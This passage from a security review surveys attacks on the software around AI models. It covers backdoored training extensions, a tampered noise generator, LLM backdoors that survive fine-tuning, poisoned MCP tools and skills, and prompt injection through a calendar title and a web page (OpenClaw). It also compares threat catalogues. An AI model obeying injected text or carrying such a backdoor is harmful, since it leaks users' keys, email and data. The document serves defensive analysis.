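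$$\rho(x) = \frac{\langle x, c\rangle}{\lVert c\rVert^2}$$

which comes out near $\alpha$ for a marked image and near zero for any other. Because the pattern covers the whole image, cropping or recolouring doesn't destroy it.

When the extension finds a marked image, it removes the noise, shows the image to the model again in many later rounds, and multiplies the image's effect on the parameters. If the accomplice has poisoned one training image in 5,000 (0.02%), then with 200 repeats and a multiplier of 5, the model learns roughly as though $0.02\% \times 200 \times 5 = 20\%$ of the images were poisoned.

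Rahaman and colleagues measured how often images with the trigger were assigned to the attacker's chosen class. With a single poisoned image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the rate rose from 0.3% without the extension to 97.2% with it. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, it rose from 0.1% to 92.9%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two percentage points. Two filters that look for poisoned training data found at least 90% of the planted images when these made up 2.5% of CIFAR-10, but both missed the planted image when there was only one.

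To explain these results, Rahaman and colleagues apply the 20% calculation to a single image, but one image is only 0.002% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so the same settings give only 2%. Either the extension repeated the image more often than they state, or the attack needs less repetition than they thought. They also tested the attack in a simple script and in ONNX Runtime itself and got identical figures. This shows that the attack works in real software, but it is not an independent measurement, because both tests began from the same trained model with the same random settings.

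A second version of the attack steals the settings that a company used to train its language model. Finding these settings can take weeks of computing. The extension hides them in the finished model as 14 bits, each spread over 1,024 parameters, and the accomplice downloads the published model and extracts them. This worked without error in all 57 runs and barely affected the model's quality, but the accomplice has to know in advance which values the settings could take.

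In both versions, the extension changes the model's parameters. Comparing hashes won't reveal the change, because it only detects files that differ from the official one, and here the official file is the altered one. Rahaman and colleagues also describe an attack on a running model's outputs, which leaves a clean model file unchanged.

Five malware scanners failed to flag the extension, but Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that the test mostly exposed a gap in the scanners' rules, which didn't cover this kind of attack. It is more worrying that the extension behaves like a legitimate one. It opens no network connections and performs the same sorts of calculation as any program that speeds up training. Signing and pinned hashes confirm that a customer has installed what the publisher released, so they don't protect the customer if the publisher is the attacker.

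Teams can switch off extension interfaces that they don't use. Rahaman and colleagues propose two further defences, neither of which they have built. One limits which numbers each extension can access. The other repeats a sample of training steps on an independent system and checks whether the results agree. Harmless extensions also produce small numerical differences, so it isn't clear how well this comparison would work. The danger varies between runtimes. ONNX Runtime gives extensions unusually wide access during training, while an extension to TensorRT, NVIDIA's runtime, can access only the inputs to its own operation.

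### A tampered random number generator

You, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionHijack*, attacked an even humbler component. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the user's text prompt. In the simplest form of the process, the starting noise $z$ and the prompt $c$ completely determine the picture:

$$\text{picture} = f(z, c)$$

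A malicious package replaces the function that supplies the noise with one that returns a value the attacker has chosen. The model file stays identical to the official release, so any check of its parameters will pass.

If the victim types the prompt the attacker prepared for, the image generator produces exactly the picture the attacker chose. You et al. confirmed this in 100 trials for each of five setups, using three versions of the popular generator Stable Diffusion. The attack also worked when the process added fresh noise at every step, because the attacker can set that noise too. The built-in filter for indecent images let through 98–100% of the attacker's pictures, because the attacker can test candidates beforehand and keep the ones that pass.

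The attack is much weaker when the attacker can't guess the prompt. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between pictures from different prompts was 0.22 at normal settings, compared with 0.11 when the noise was truly random. The attack therefore biases the pictures measurably but falls far short of controlling them. You et al. write in their summary that the attack works independently of the user's prompt, but only this weaker result supports that claim.

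They also call the attack "inherently undetectable", which seems wrong. In their own illustration, three runs of the same prompt give the same picture of a cat, which an ordinary user would probably notice. A tester could draw two samples from the noise function and see whether they match, or repeat the test after restarting the program in case the attacker had fixed only the starting point of the sequence. A careful attacker might tamper with the noise only for certain prompts, but a hash check on the installed packages could still find the malicious code. The attack does escape checks on the model itself, which is still a serious problem.

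Nothing in the NIST taxonomy fits this attack well. The closest match is source code control, but NIST links that only to backdoors planted during training, and this attack happens when the model is in use. In ATLAS, it fits under "AI software" as a compromised dependency.

As a defence, You and colleagues fed the model noise from a quantum device, which produces unpredictable numbers, and the pictures then varied as much as they normally do. The special hardware is probably unnecessary, since the researchers concede that the randomness built into an operating system or processor would also defeat the attack as they built it. Either source works because the noise goes straight to the model and bypasses the corrupted function. An attacker whose code is already running in the same program might be able to intercept noise from either source, so checking the packages is still the more basic protection.

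## How does such software pass attacks on to the systems that use it?

A tampered random number generator damages a model that is separate from it, and other software around models can work the same way. Such software acts as a carrier when an attack passes through it, without misleading the component itself, to a model that someone else trains or runs. The harm depends partly on how long the attack lasts after that. Security specialists discuss this as "persistence", a word that has three meanings here.

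### Three meanings of "persist"

MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS list persistence as a tactic, in which attackers try to keep their access to a system across restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. An intruder could do this by adding a line to the converter's startup script that makes the program contact the intruder's server every morning.

A corrupted artefact can also survive reuse. A customer might download a model with a backdoor, convert it, train it further and build it into a product. The backdoor may still work in that product, even though the attacker never had access to any of the customer's machines.

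In its third meaning, "persist" describes the tactics in the catalogue that still apply after a team takes the model out of its threat review. Persistence in the first sense is one of these tactics, because the converter runs on an ordinary computer where an intruder can keep a foothold.

ATLAS does not distinguish between the first two meanings. In one of its case studies, an attacker used a tool that rewrites programs to make "mutant" variants of a ransomware sample, then uploaded them to a platform that security companies use. Several companies began to classify the variants as part of that ransomware family, although most of the files wouldn't run. MITRE classifies the poisoning step as persistence, although only the bad data lasted and the attacker had no foothold at any of these companies.

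Defenders can end a foothold by removing the intruder and closing the way in, but to end the second kind of persistence, somebody has to find and replace the corrupted artefact everywhere it has gone.

### Datasets, registries and converters as carriers

The platform in the ransomware case accepted files and passed them on, as its owners intended, and the harm happened when other companies' models learned from them. A labelling tool can pass on false labels in the same way. If an attacker uses an annotator's stolen password to change some labels, the tool saves and exports them as usual. Because the tool makes no predictions, its developers have no wrong predictions to notice.

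Registries and converters can also pass on a corrupted model. In another ATLAS case study, researchers edited an open language model, GPT-J-6B, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the original's. The two models' accuracy on a standard test differed by only 0.1%, so a customer who ran that test would have found nothing wrong. A converter that works correctly would also preserve the edit, or a backdoor, because it is designed to keep the model's behaviour the same in the new format.

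A converter can also pass on instructions hidden in the template stored beside a model's parameters. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe tested poisoned templates that added the attacker's instructions only when a trigger appeared. MITRE records that the attack worked on eighteen models from seven families and could leak data or insert the attacker's code into software the model wrote.

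### Do backdoors survive further training?

Companies often train a downloaded model further before they use it. For example, Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 from another company's model, Kimi K2.5 (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, 2026). If this extra training removed backdoors, a registry that distributed a backdoored model would do little harm.

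Early studies found that backdoors could survive reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and gets a reward for good ones. As Zhan and colleagues recount, Hubinger and others reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors which made a model write insecure code stayed active through safety training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert and others found that rewarding agents for completed tasks made them better at honest work but left the backdoor's success rate essentially unchanged.

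Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, weakens a backdoor more, unless the attacker has prepared for it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes P-Trojan, an attack that slows this weakening by choosing trigger words for which learning the backdoor and learning ordinary tasks change the model's weights in similar directions. The paper reports over 99% persistence across series of fine-tuning tasks on models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 families.

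Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They planted it in three coding models, with a harmless-looking code comment as the trigger. An agent that read the comment was supposed to upload the project's `.env` file, which often contains passwords, to the attacker. The researchers then trained each model as a developer unaware of the backdoor would, with 3,000 fine-tuning updates on successful coding sessions, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. At each stage, they gave the model 100 partial sessions containing the comment and counted how often it tried to upload the file.

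The ordinary backdoor worked every time before the developer's training. The "prepared" one had extra training before release to help it last.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Prepared, after fine-tuning | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
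| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The preparation rests on a simple approximation. Let $L_b$ measure how badly the model performs the backdoor, and $L_c$ how badly it performs the developer's clean examples. One small training step of size $\eta$ on the clean examples changes the parameters $\theta$, and the backdoor's loss becomes roughly

$$L_b(\theta - \eta \nabla L_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\,\langle \nabla L_b, \nabla L_c\rangle$$

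The first term on the right is small if the backdoor is strong to begin with. The product in the second term is positive if clean training and backdoor training push the parameters in similar directions, so that the developer's training strengthens the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues trained the prepared version to reduce the first term and increase the product, without seeing the developer's data.

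They also suggest that reinforcement learning can make a surviving backdoor stronger, but the evidence is weak. In a second test, where the comment came as early as possible in the session, the ordinary backdoor in the largest model went from 6 successes in 100 to 12, a difference that could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor that had survived fine-tuning.

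There are two reasons to think that a real attack would be harder. The attacker's and the developer's training sessions came from the same public collection, though from different tasks, so the attacker had a good idea of what the developer's data would look like. And the backdoor badly damaged the largest model. The clean version solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, but the version with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7% on release. Anyone who compared it with the genuine model would probably have looked for an explanation. (The clean 7-billion model solved none of these tasks, so it had nothing to lose.)

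Even a weakened backdoor is a problem, because an attacker can leave the trigger in many places. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 52%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 89%.

Testing a model before fine-tuning it may not be enough either. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists an attack whose backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model. A registry's operators therefore can't rely on customers' training to remove a backdoor, or assume that a model that shows no backdoor in the registry won't show one later.

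### Tools that give an agent instructions

A tool server can pass on an attack without a training run, because a language model reads the server's text while working. Many such servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The July 2026 ATLAS data lists three places where an attacker can poison a tool.

An attack can reach an agent through a tool's description, which the agent reads to learn what the tool does. In April 2025, Invariant Labs wrote a description that told agents to read the user's login keys and copy them into an unnecessary field when calling the tool. The keys then went to the server with the ordinary request. A poisoned description can also change how an agent uses a different, trusted tool, because the agent may read all the descriptions together.

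Attacks can also come through a tool's code. In 2025 an impostor registered the unclaimed package name `postmark-mcp`, after the email delivery service Postmark, and published working versions of a tool that let agents send email through the service. After the package had passed 1,000 downloads a week, version 1.0.16 added the impostor's address as a hidden recipient of every email. MITRE calls this a "rug pull", and it works because people tend to check a package more carefully when they first adopt it than when they update it. The agent's model followed no malicious instruction, so making it immune to prompt injection would not have prevented the leak.

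The third is the tool's response. When the tool itself is malicious or compromised, MITRE rates this as only "Feasible". But an uncompromised tool can also return a poisoned response if an attacker has planted text where the tool will retrieve it. MITRE lists this as a separate technique, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099), and it is the clearest case of a carrier.

In August 2025, the security company SafeBreach demonstrated a real attack through a calendar lookup. A stranger could put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation, and when the victim asked Google's assistant, Gemini, about upcoming events, it read the title with the other event details. A later reply as ordinary as "Thanks" then triggered the instructions. The researchers used this to delete calendar events, retrieve email and control windows and boilers in a connected home.

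### Poisoned skills and the OpenClaw investigation

Agents can also use skills, which are small packages of written instructions, often with scripts. A malicious skill can attack through its text, its scripts or both. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a skill runs on the user's own computer with the user's permissions, whereas MCP code usually runs on a separately managed server.

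The original ATLAS entry *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0104) covered creating and publishing tools that may contain a prompt injection. In it, MITRE warned that the registries for these tools "may be largely unregulated". By July 2026 MITRE had moved this material to AML.T0115.002, under a broader technique that also covers poisoned datasets and models. The new version adds hidden code and manipulative responses, and MITRE labels it Realized. The move makes sense because publishing a poisoned tool is much the same act as publishing a poisoned model, but a team that cited T0104 in an old review will need to update the reference.

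Many of the documented cases involve OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own devices and was previously called ClawdBot. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on it, all from the preceding three weeks:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the public internet, and could read passwords for other services from the settings.
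- The same researcher published a poisoned skill on ClawdHub, a registry for OpenClaw skills. It got the agent to run a command that contacted the researcher's server.
- Another attack took over the user's computer after a single click on a malicious link.
- HiddenLayer, a security company, took control of the agent through instructions on a web page.

The last case shows how text on a web page can give an attacker continuing access to an agent. The victim asked OpenClaw to summarise the page, and the instructions on it made the agent run a script. The script added further instructions to a settings file that OpenClaw includes in every new conversation, so taking down the page would not have removed them. From then on, whenever the user said hello, the agent fetched a list of tasks from HiddenLayer's server and carried them out.

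MITRE calls these cases "critical incidents", but its ATLAS data classes all four as exercises. They are good evidence of what attackers could do to OpenClaw but weak evidence of what criminals were doing. The attack graph that MITRE drew from them has the same limitation. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, says that the team deduced "chokepoint techniques" that adversaries rely on. Prompt injection and changes to an agent's settings are plausible candidates, but four demonstrations are too few to establish how often real attackers use them.

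In its investigation, MITRE mentions more than 4,000 downloads of the poisoned skill in an hour, but connects them to flaws in the registry's interface that created "a false sense of trust". The later ATLAS entry records 16 users who downloaded and ran the skill in its first eight hours. The 4,000 figure seems to reflect how easily somebody could fake popularity, so the count of 16 users is probably the better measure of how many people were exposed.

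Criminals have used the same registry, now called ClawHub, on a larger scale. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure of over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills* gives a figure of 1,184 from the security company Antiy. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed only 76, but its researchers checked skills by hand and didn't have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. These totals are probably a poor guide to the number of attackers, because *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most came from a few large campaigns. It also found that most were familiar supply chain attacks in a new form.

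Malicious skills look much rarer in broader collections. Liu and colleagues searched 98,380 skills from two other registries for suspicious patterns, then ran the 4,287 matches in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, and a manual review confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630 of all the skills examined. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers never ran skills that matched no pattern, and their test would have missed any skill that waited more than a minute before doing harm. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) likewise reports 82 skills with a hidden malicious purpose among 134,934.

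### Why fixes spread slowly

A fix has to pass through the same stages as the attack, and a different organisation controls each one. Suppose the converter's team repairs a flaw, a software company includes the repaired converter in its product, and a hospital installs the product. If each of the three publishes or installs updates once a month, on unrelated dates, the fix waits half a month on average at each stage. Even if nobody is careless, the fix takes a month and a half on average to reach the hospital, and can take up to three months.

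Version pinning adds to the delay. The pins that blocked the malicious LiteLLM releases would also have blocked an urgent fix until someone changed them.

Some copies have no update route. A fork, for example, is a separate copy of a project, and its own maintainers have to notice a fix and copy it across. Malicious skills also spread through copying. *Technical Report* describes attackers republishing the same skill under new names and new authors, so removing one listing left the others in place. Registry maintainers removed all 157 of the skills that Liu and colleagues reported, but those registries mainly index code stored elsewhere, so removing a listing doesn't by itself delete the original or any installed copies. MITRE likewise notes that installed copies of `postmark-mcp` may keep leaking email after the package has been removed.

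Uninstalling a malicious skill may not end the attack. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill called `project-init` that changes the agent's own setup when it first runs. Every later session then fetches and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never calls the skill again. OpenClaw's memory creates a similar problem. According to MITRE, it stores web pages, users' commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no record of trust and no expiry date. An owner would therefore have trouble identifying the entries a malicious skill had written in order to remove them.

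If a registry discovers a backdoor in a model, it can publish the file's hash so that customers can search for copies. But fine-tuning changes the parameters and therefore the hash, so the search will miss every copy that somebody has trained further. To identify those, customers would need a record of which model theirs came from. Replacing the original with a clean version doesn't repair the models derived from it, and their owners may have to repeat the fine-tuning.

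Deleting a bad or outdated model can expose programs that still refer to it to a new attack. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 that an attacker could register a deleted Hugging Face author name and publish a malicious model at the old address. Programs that still used the address then fetched the replacement. Unit 42 used this method to run code in model services at Google and Microsoft, and found reusable addresses in source code, documentation and example notebooks. Referring to an exact version would have been safer than naming only the model.

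Most of the delays with precise dates come at the start of this process. On 29 April 2026, Microsoft told Anthropic that text in a GitHub comment could make its coding agent, Claude Code, reveal an access key. Anthropic released a fix six days later, on 5 May. That delay, like the hours PyPI took to quarantine LiteLLM, shows only how quickly the source stopped supplying a bad version. The time until the last copy is gone is much harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the copies.

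### Who is responsible when the carrier works as designed?

Whoever runs the model is the easiest party to hold responsible, because that company decided what the model may do and let outside text reach it, though the model can't reliably separate data from instructions. MITRE mostly follows this view in its advice on OpenClaw. It recommends requiring a person's approval for some actions, limiting the tools an agent can use after it has read untrusted material, and separating the part of an agent that reads such material from the part with powerful permissions. For poisoned datasets, whoever trains the model has the corresponding duty, since they can check the examples before using them.

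No one can reasonably expect a calendar company to recognise every dangerous sentence. A security team might have a real meeting called "Ignore previous instructions", and a filter that deleted the title would break the calendar for its human users. The company also can't know which model will read an entry or what that model has permission to do.

A carrier often has information that the model's owner lacks. A calendar has a record of whether an entry came from the user or a stranger, and could return that along with the title. A labelling tool records which account changed which label, and can keep that history so that a customer can undo one annotator's work. Only a registry can prevent a stranger from taking over a deleted author's name. None of these measures requires the carrier's developers to understand machine learning, and most are ordinary good practice.

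Passing on attacks is harder to excuse in a skill registry than in a calendar, because registries distribute programs. Some already scan for malware, though not very successfully. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills across seven registries, 262 of them in three that claim to have security protections. Automatically rejecting every suspicious skill wouldn't work well, since only 157 of the 4,287 that Liu and colleagues tested were malicious. But two of those researchers reviewed by hand all 762 that had misbehaved when run, and a registry with tens of thousands of skills could probably do the same.

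Each party should deal with what it can see and change. The carrier should control who can add material, track where it came from and withdraw it if it proves bad, while the model's owner should limit the damage that any outside text can do. Sometimes one company has both roles. Google supplies both the calendar and the assistant in SafeBreach's attack, so it can't reasonably leave the problem to someone else.

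## Do the catalogues together cover the parts that are not the model?

The NIST taxonomy, ATLAS and ATT&CK were not designed as a set that covers every part of an AI system. NIST leaves ordinary software attacks to other catalogues, and MITRE has only begun to connect ATLAS with ATT&CK. OWASP and Cisco publish lists that may fill some of the gaps, and a few research groups have tried to measure how well such lists fit the attacks.

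### The three OWASP lists

OWASP publishes separate "Top 10" lists for machine learning, applications built on language models, and agents. Each list has only ten entries, so each entry is much broader than an ATLAS technique.

OWASP's machine learning list dates from 2023 and is still a draft. Several entries, such as membership inference and input manipulation (OWASP's broader name for evasion), need a trained model that answers queries. Data poisoning (ML02), supply chain attacks (ML06), transfer learning attacks (ML07) and model poisoning (ML10) can begin before any model runs. OWASP also intends the list to cover the "security hygiene" of engineering workflows, even where there is no attacker, whereas NIST leaves out failures of that kind.

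ML02, OWASP's entry on data poisoning, suits the spam filter that ships one number. Its first example is a spam classifier, and it recommends having several people label the data, restricting access to it, and checking it for sudden changes. Whoever collects and stores the data would do this work, and a labelling tool could help with most of it.

The Japanese translation of OWASP's supply chain entry, *ML06:2023 ML サプライチェーン攻撃 (ML Supply Chain Attacks)*, directly names infrastructure, including platforms for managing data and models, public model hubs, and other specialist software for testing and deploying models. It advises teams to restrict access from the internet to these platforms' web interfaces, which would probably have protected some of ShadowRay's victims. Other advice in the entry has aged badly. It recommends pip, Python's standard installer, as a source with strict vetting, but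 pip normally fetches packages from PyPI, where anybody can publish. It also tells teams to keep packages up to date, but people received the malicious LiteLLM releases by installing the newest version.

OWASP (2026) published the current list for language model applications on 3 August, and Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for agents, describes each entry. Supply Chain (LLM04) covers training data, base models, deployment platforms, conversion pipelines and adapters, which are small add-on files that adjust a model. The format converter is in scope because somebody who tampers with a conversion service can corrupt a model without touching the customer's code. The 2026 edition adds the case where a model file doesn't match its label. Documentation can describe a model's origin without guaranteeing it, so customers also need hashes and signatures.

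Two other entries apply to software with no model. Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) extends to any point where people ingest, transform or reuse data, which includes labelling tools and dataset converters. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) covers databases that look up text by similarity of meaning. These databases may receive the numerical descriptions of the text ready-made and run no model themselves, but a mistake in their access controls can still expose one customer's documents to another.

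Tool servers no longer have their own OWASP entry. The 2023 edition had one, Insecure Plugin Design, but later editions split its contents between Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool may do, and Supply Chain, which covers where it came from. Neither heading would prompt the developer of a calendar plugin to ask who can write the text that the plugin returns. That question now belongs under Prompt Injection, where OWASP lists tool output as one route for an attack.

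*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten further risks for agents. The closest to tool servers is Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04), which covers poisoned components that an agent uses while running. Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) affects the stores where agents keep their memories, and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) affects the channels between agents. Neither a store nor a channel has to run a model, but the harm still comes through an agent, so little in the list applies to the converter or the spam filter.

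According to Respan, OWASP wrote one of the last two lists for models that serve as a component of an application and the other for models that act on their own. A tool server with no model fits neither description, so its developers have to read both lists. OWASP's longer guide to AI security may be easier for them to use. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* treats the environment where people collect, store and prepare data as an attack surface in its own right.

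### Cisco's framework and an earlier attempt

In their 2022 survey, Chen and Babar gave attacks on the surrounding software a separate heading, "system-oriented" attacks, but found few papers to put under it. Some of the attacks they list under data and models don't need a running model either. Seven of the 14 data-attack studies they summarise concern the data collection and management stage. Chen and Babar also warned that open-source libraries and pre-trained models make it easy for attacks to spread between systems, a description that fits the LiteLLM campaign well.

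Cisco covers the supply chain much more extensively. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, and its supply chain list has 22 threat types in four groups. Its examples of supply chain attacks include compromised training infrastructure and backdoored libraries, neither of which requires a running model. Cisco also includes tampering with a tool server's responses, under the objective "Communication Compromise", and this can happen even if the server runs no model.

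Cisco also rated its own catalogue and others on seven dimensions, giving its own "Yes" on all seven. On supply chains, it gave ATLAS, NIST and OWASP "Partial". Those ratings are fair, but they don't distinguish NIST's one index entry from ATLAS's several branches. On "Multi-agent/tools", Cisco gave ATLAS a "No" in December 2025, although MITRE had added techniques about agents three months earlier. Cisco may have been thinking mainly of several agents working together, but "Partial" would still have been more accurate.

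### What a coverage score measures

Coverage is the share of a stated set of threats for which a catalogue has an entry. For $N$ threats, it is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the catalogue has an entry for threat $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Some researchers also allow a value in between for a partial match.

A catalogue's measured coverage depends heavily on who writes the list of threats used to test it. Suppose a catalogue has five entries: evasion, extraction, membership inference, data poisoning and malicious packages. Two teams each measure it against the six threats that worry them most.

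| Threats to a spam filtering service | Entry? | Threats to a format converter | Entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Yes | Malicious file | No |
| Extraction | Yes | Malicious package | Yes |
| Membership inference | Yes | Data poisoning | Yes |
| Data poisoning | Yes | Tampered build tool | No |
| Malicious package | Yes | Stolen publishing password | No |
| Stolen administrator password | No | Overload by a huge file | No |
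| Coverage | 5/6 = 83% | Coverage | 2/6 = 33% |

The converter's team could raise its figure without improving anything. If the team split "malicious package" into a hijacked account, a lookalike name and a bad dependency of a dependency, the catalogue would cover four threats out of eight, or 50%. The formula also gives a brief overload the same weight as a stolen publishing password, which could let an attacker reach every customer. A team could assign weights to the threats, but then the figure would depend on the weights too.

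OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, and OWASP suggests using it to find gaps in coverage. A team can use it to find a framework that has no control for one of the 51, but not to find a threat missing from all four lists.

Agreement between the catalogues is not strong evidence that they are complete, because some of the same people work on them. For example, Apostol Vassilev of NIST sat on the expert review board for OWASP's list for agents.

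### A comparison of 16 frameworks

The most ambitious attempt to measure coverage, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), deals with systems in which several agents work together. The researchers wrote an 86-chapter technical description of such systems, then had a generative model propose threats to each part. A certified specialist in agents reviewed the roughly 1,700 candidates. The final list has 193 main threats in nine categories, and the researchers scored 16 frameworks against each threat on a three-point scale.

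OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind the list for agents, came first overall with 65.3%. It also led for the design phase, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office led for development and operation. Across all the frameworks, the lowest average score was 1.231 for non-determinism, where the same request can lead an agent to act differently each time, followed by 1.340 for data leakage. Five threats had no coverage in any framework.

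Nguyen and colleagues also state that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category, which seems impossible if one of them covers 65.3% of the whole. The figures do fit together if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be $0.653 \times 3 = 1.96$, just below the 2 that the researchers expected as a minimum. On such a scale, though, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. If no coverage counted as zero, OWASP would score

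$$\frac{1.96 - 1}{2} = 48\%$$

and the average for non-determinism would be about 12%. This reading is only a guess about the method, but it would explain both statements, and it makes the leading framework look a good deal less complete.

The list of threats also puts some frameworks at a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to propose only threats that differ from those already documented for single models, and named the NIST taxonomy as one of the documents not to repeat. That is a sensible way to look for new threats, but it means NIST would score poorly partly because the researchers had excluded the threats it covers.

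Some of the 193 threats concern software that runs no model. An agent may need a person's approval before it does something risky, and the approval screen is an ordinary program. If the program automatically approves requests left unanswered for two hours, an attacker can submit one on a Friday when nobody will look until Monday. The screen might also label a request "Update customer record" without making clear that the agent will change a live database directly.

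These are useful additions, because a team could easily overlook the approval screen. But two entries cover suggestions that run tools without the user's knowledge, so a framework that deals with this problem could get credit twice. And none of the nine categories is specifically about opening files or checking suppliers, so the scores are little help in judging how well a framework would serve the converter's team.

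### Matching attacks with safeguards

A team that finds the right entry for an attack still has to decide what to do about it. *Your ATs to Ts* (Hamer, Bowen et al., 2025) matches ATT&CK's techniques with tasks in the Proactive Software Supply Chain Risk Management (P-SSCRM) framework. P-SSCRM combines the advice of ten other frameworks into 73 tasks, such as updating dependencies or requiring programmers to sign their changes.

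The first version, from July 2025, matched 94 of ATT&CK's 203 techniques to at least one safeguard task and used 42 of the 73 tasks. A revision in August 2026 raised these figures to 136 techniques and 43 tasks, leaving 67 techniques and 30 tasks unmatched.

Hamer and colleagues found the matching itself difficult. They used four methods:

- following existing links from one framework to another
- asking a language model about each pair
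- comparing P-SSCRM with the mitigations that MITRE lists in ATT&CK
- reading 106 reports on three well-known supply chain attacks: SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils

The methods produced 4,458 different pairs but hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore kept only the 251 pairs that at least three methods supported. For the revision, two people judged 437 more pairs by hand and agreed much better, at 0.85, although at least two methods had already supported each of these pairs.

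The finished mapping has some surprising gaps. ATT&CK's Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) has 21 safeguards, more than any other technique. But they don't include separating environments (E.3.2) or securing the automated build system (E.2.4), which are close to the measures LiteLLM's developers wished they had taken. Both appear under Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) instead. User Execution (T1204), the nearest match for opening a malicious model file, has only one safeguard. When a safeguard is missing from a technique, it means only that too few methods supported the pairing, not that the safeguard wouldn't work.

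The mapping also uses a version of ATT&CK from before MITRE added prompt injection. For the 2026 revision, Hamer and colleagues added only techniques seen in the three attacks, all of which targeted ordinary software. A labelling company would find little in the mapping about false labels.

### A finer catalogue of supply chain attacks

T1195 is also very broad. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the process that built the software, while NotPetya spread through a malicious update. *Bridging MITRE ATT&CK and OSC&R* (Islam, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that ATT&CK puts both under the same heading. The Open Software Supply Chain Attack Reference (OSC&R) divides such attacks more finely, with techniques for build systems, third-party components and updates.

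Islam and colleagues split 20 security companies' reports on supply chain attacks into 2,254 passages of about a sentence each and labelled every passage with the catalogue it fitted.

| Which catalogue fits? | Passages | Share of the attack passages |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 377 | 45% |
| ATT&CK only | 296 | 35% |
| OSC&R only | 162 | 19% |

The other 1,419 passages described no attack. By this count, ATT&CK covers 81% of the attack passages and OSC&R 65%, so neither can replace the other.

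Two choices by Islam and colleagues affect these figures. They used T1195 only when a report didn't specify how the attackers had compromised the supply chain. Under a looser rule, many of the 162 passages could also have had an ATT&CK label, though not a very informative one. They also selected only reports with at least five passages that fitted both catalogues, which probably exaggerates the overlap.

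Passages that fitted both catalogues were the hardest to classify. One of the language models that Islam and colleagues trained got 70% of them wrong, most often by recognising only the ATT&CK part. The models were small and trained on few examples, so this is weak evidence of what current systems could do. The human results are more informative. Two annotators agreed well on which catalogue a passage fitted (0.857), but less well on the exact technique (0.654). Someone who uses both catalogues should expect some debatable choices.

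### Do catalogues trail the attacks?

Critics can fairly say that most catalogues add an attack only after someone has carried it out. Invariant Labs demonstrated a poisoned tool description in April 2025, and MITRE added a branch for agent tools to the ATLAS supply chain entry eleven months later. MITRE added prompt injection to ATT&CK three years after adding it to ATLAS, partly because it had kept attacks on AI out of ATT&CK. Sotiropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that OWASP designed its agent list in response to risks that incidents had revealed. Respan reports a similar admission about the 2026 list for language models, that the incidents behind several additions happened before the list had a category for them.

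People usually defend a demand for evidence by saying that it keeps out speculation. The work of Nguyen and colleagues shows why that matters. When a model can propose 1,700 threats, a team needs some way to decide which to read first. The five threats that no framework covers could be serious oversights or attacks that nobody will ever attempt, and the score doesn't show which.

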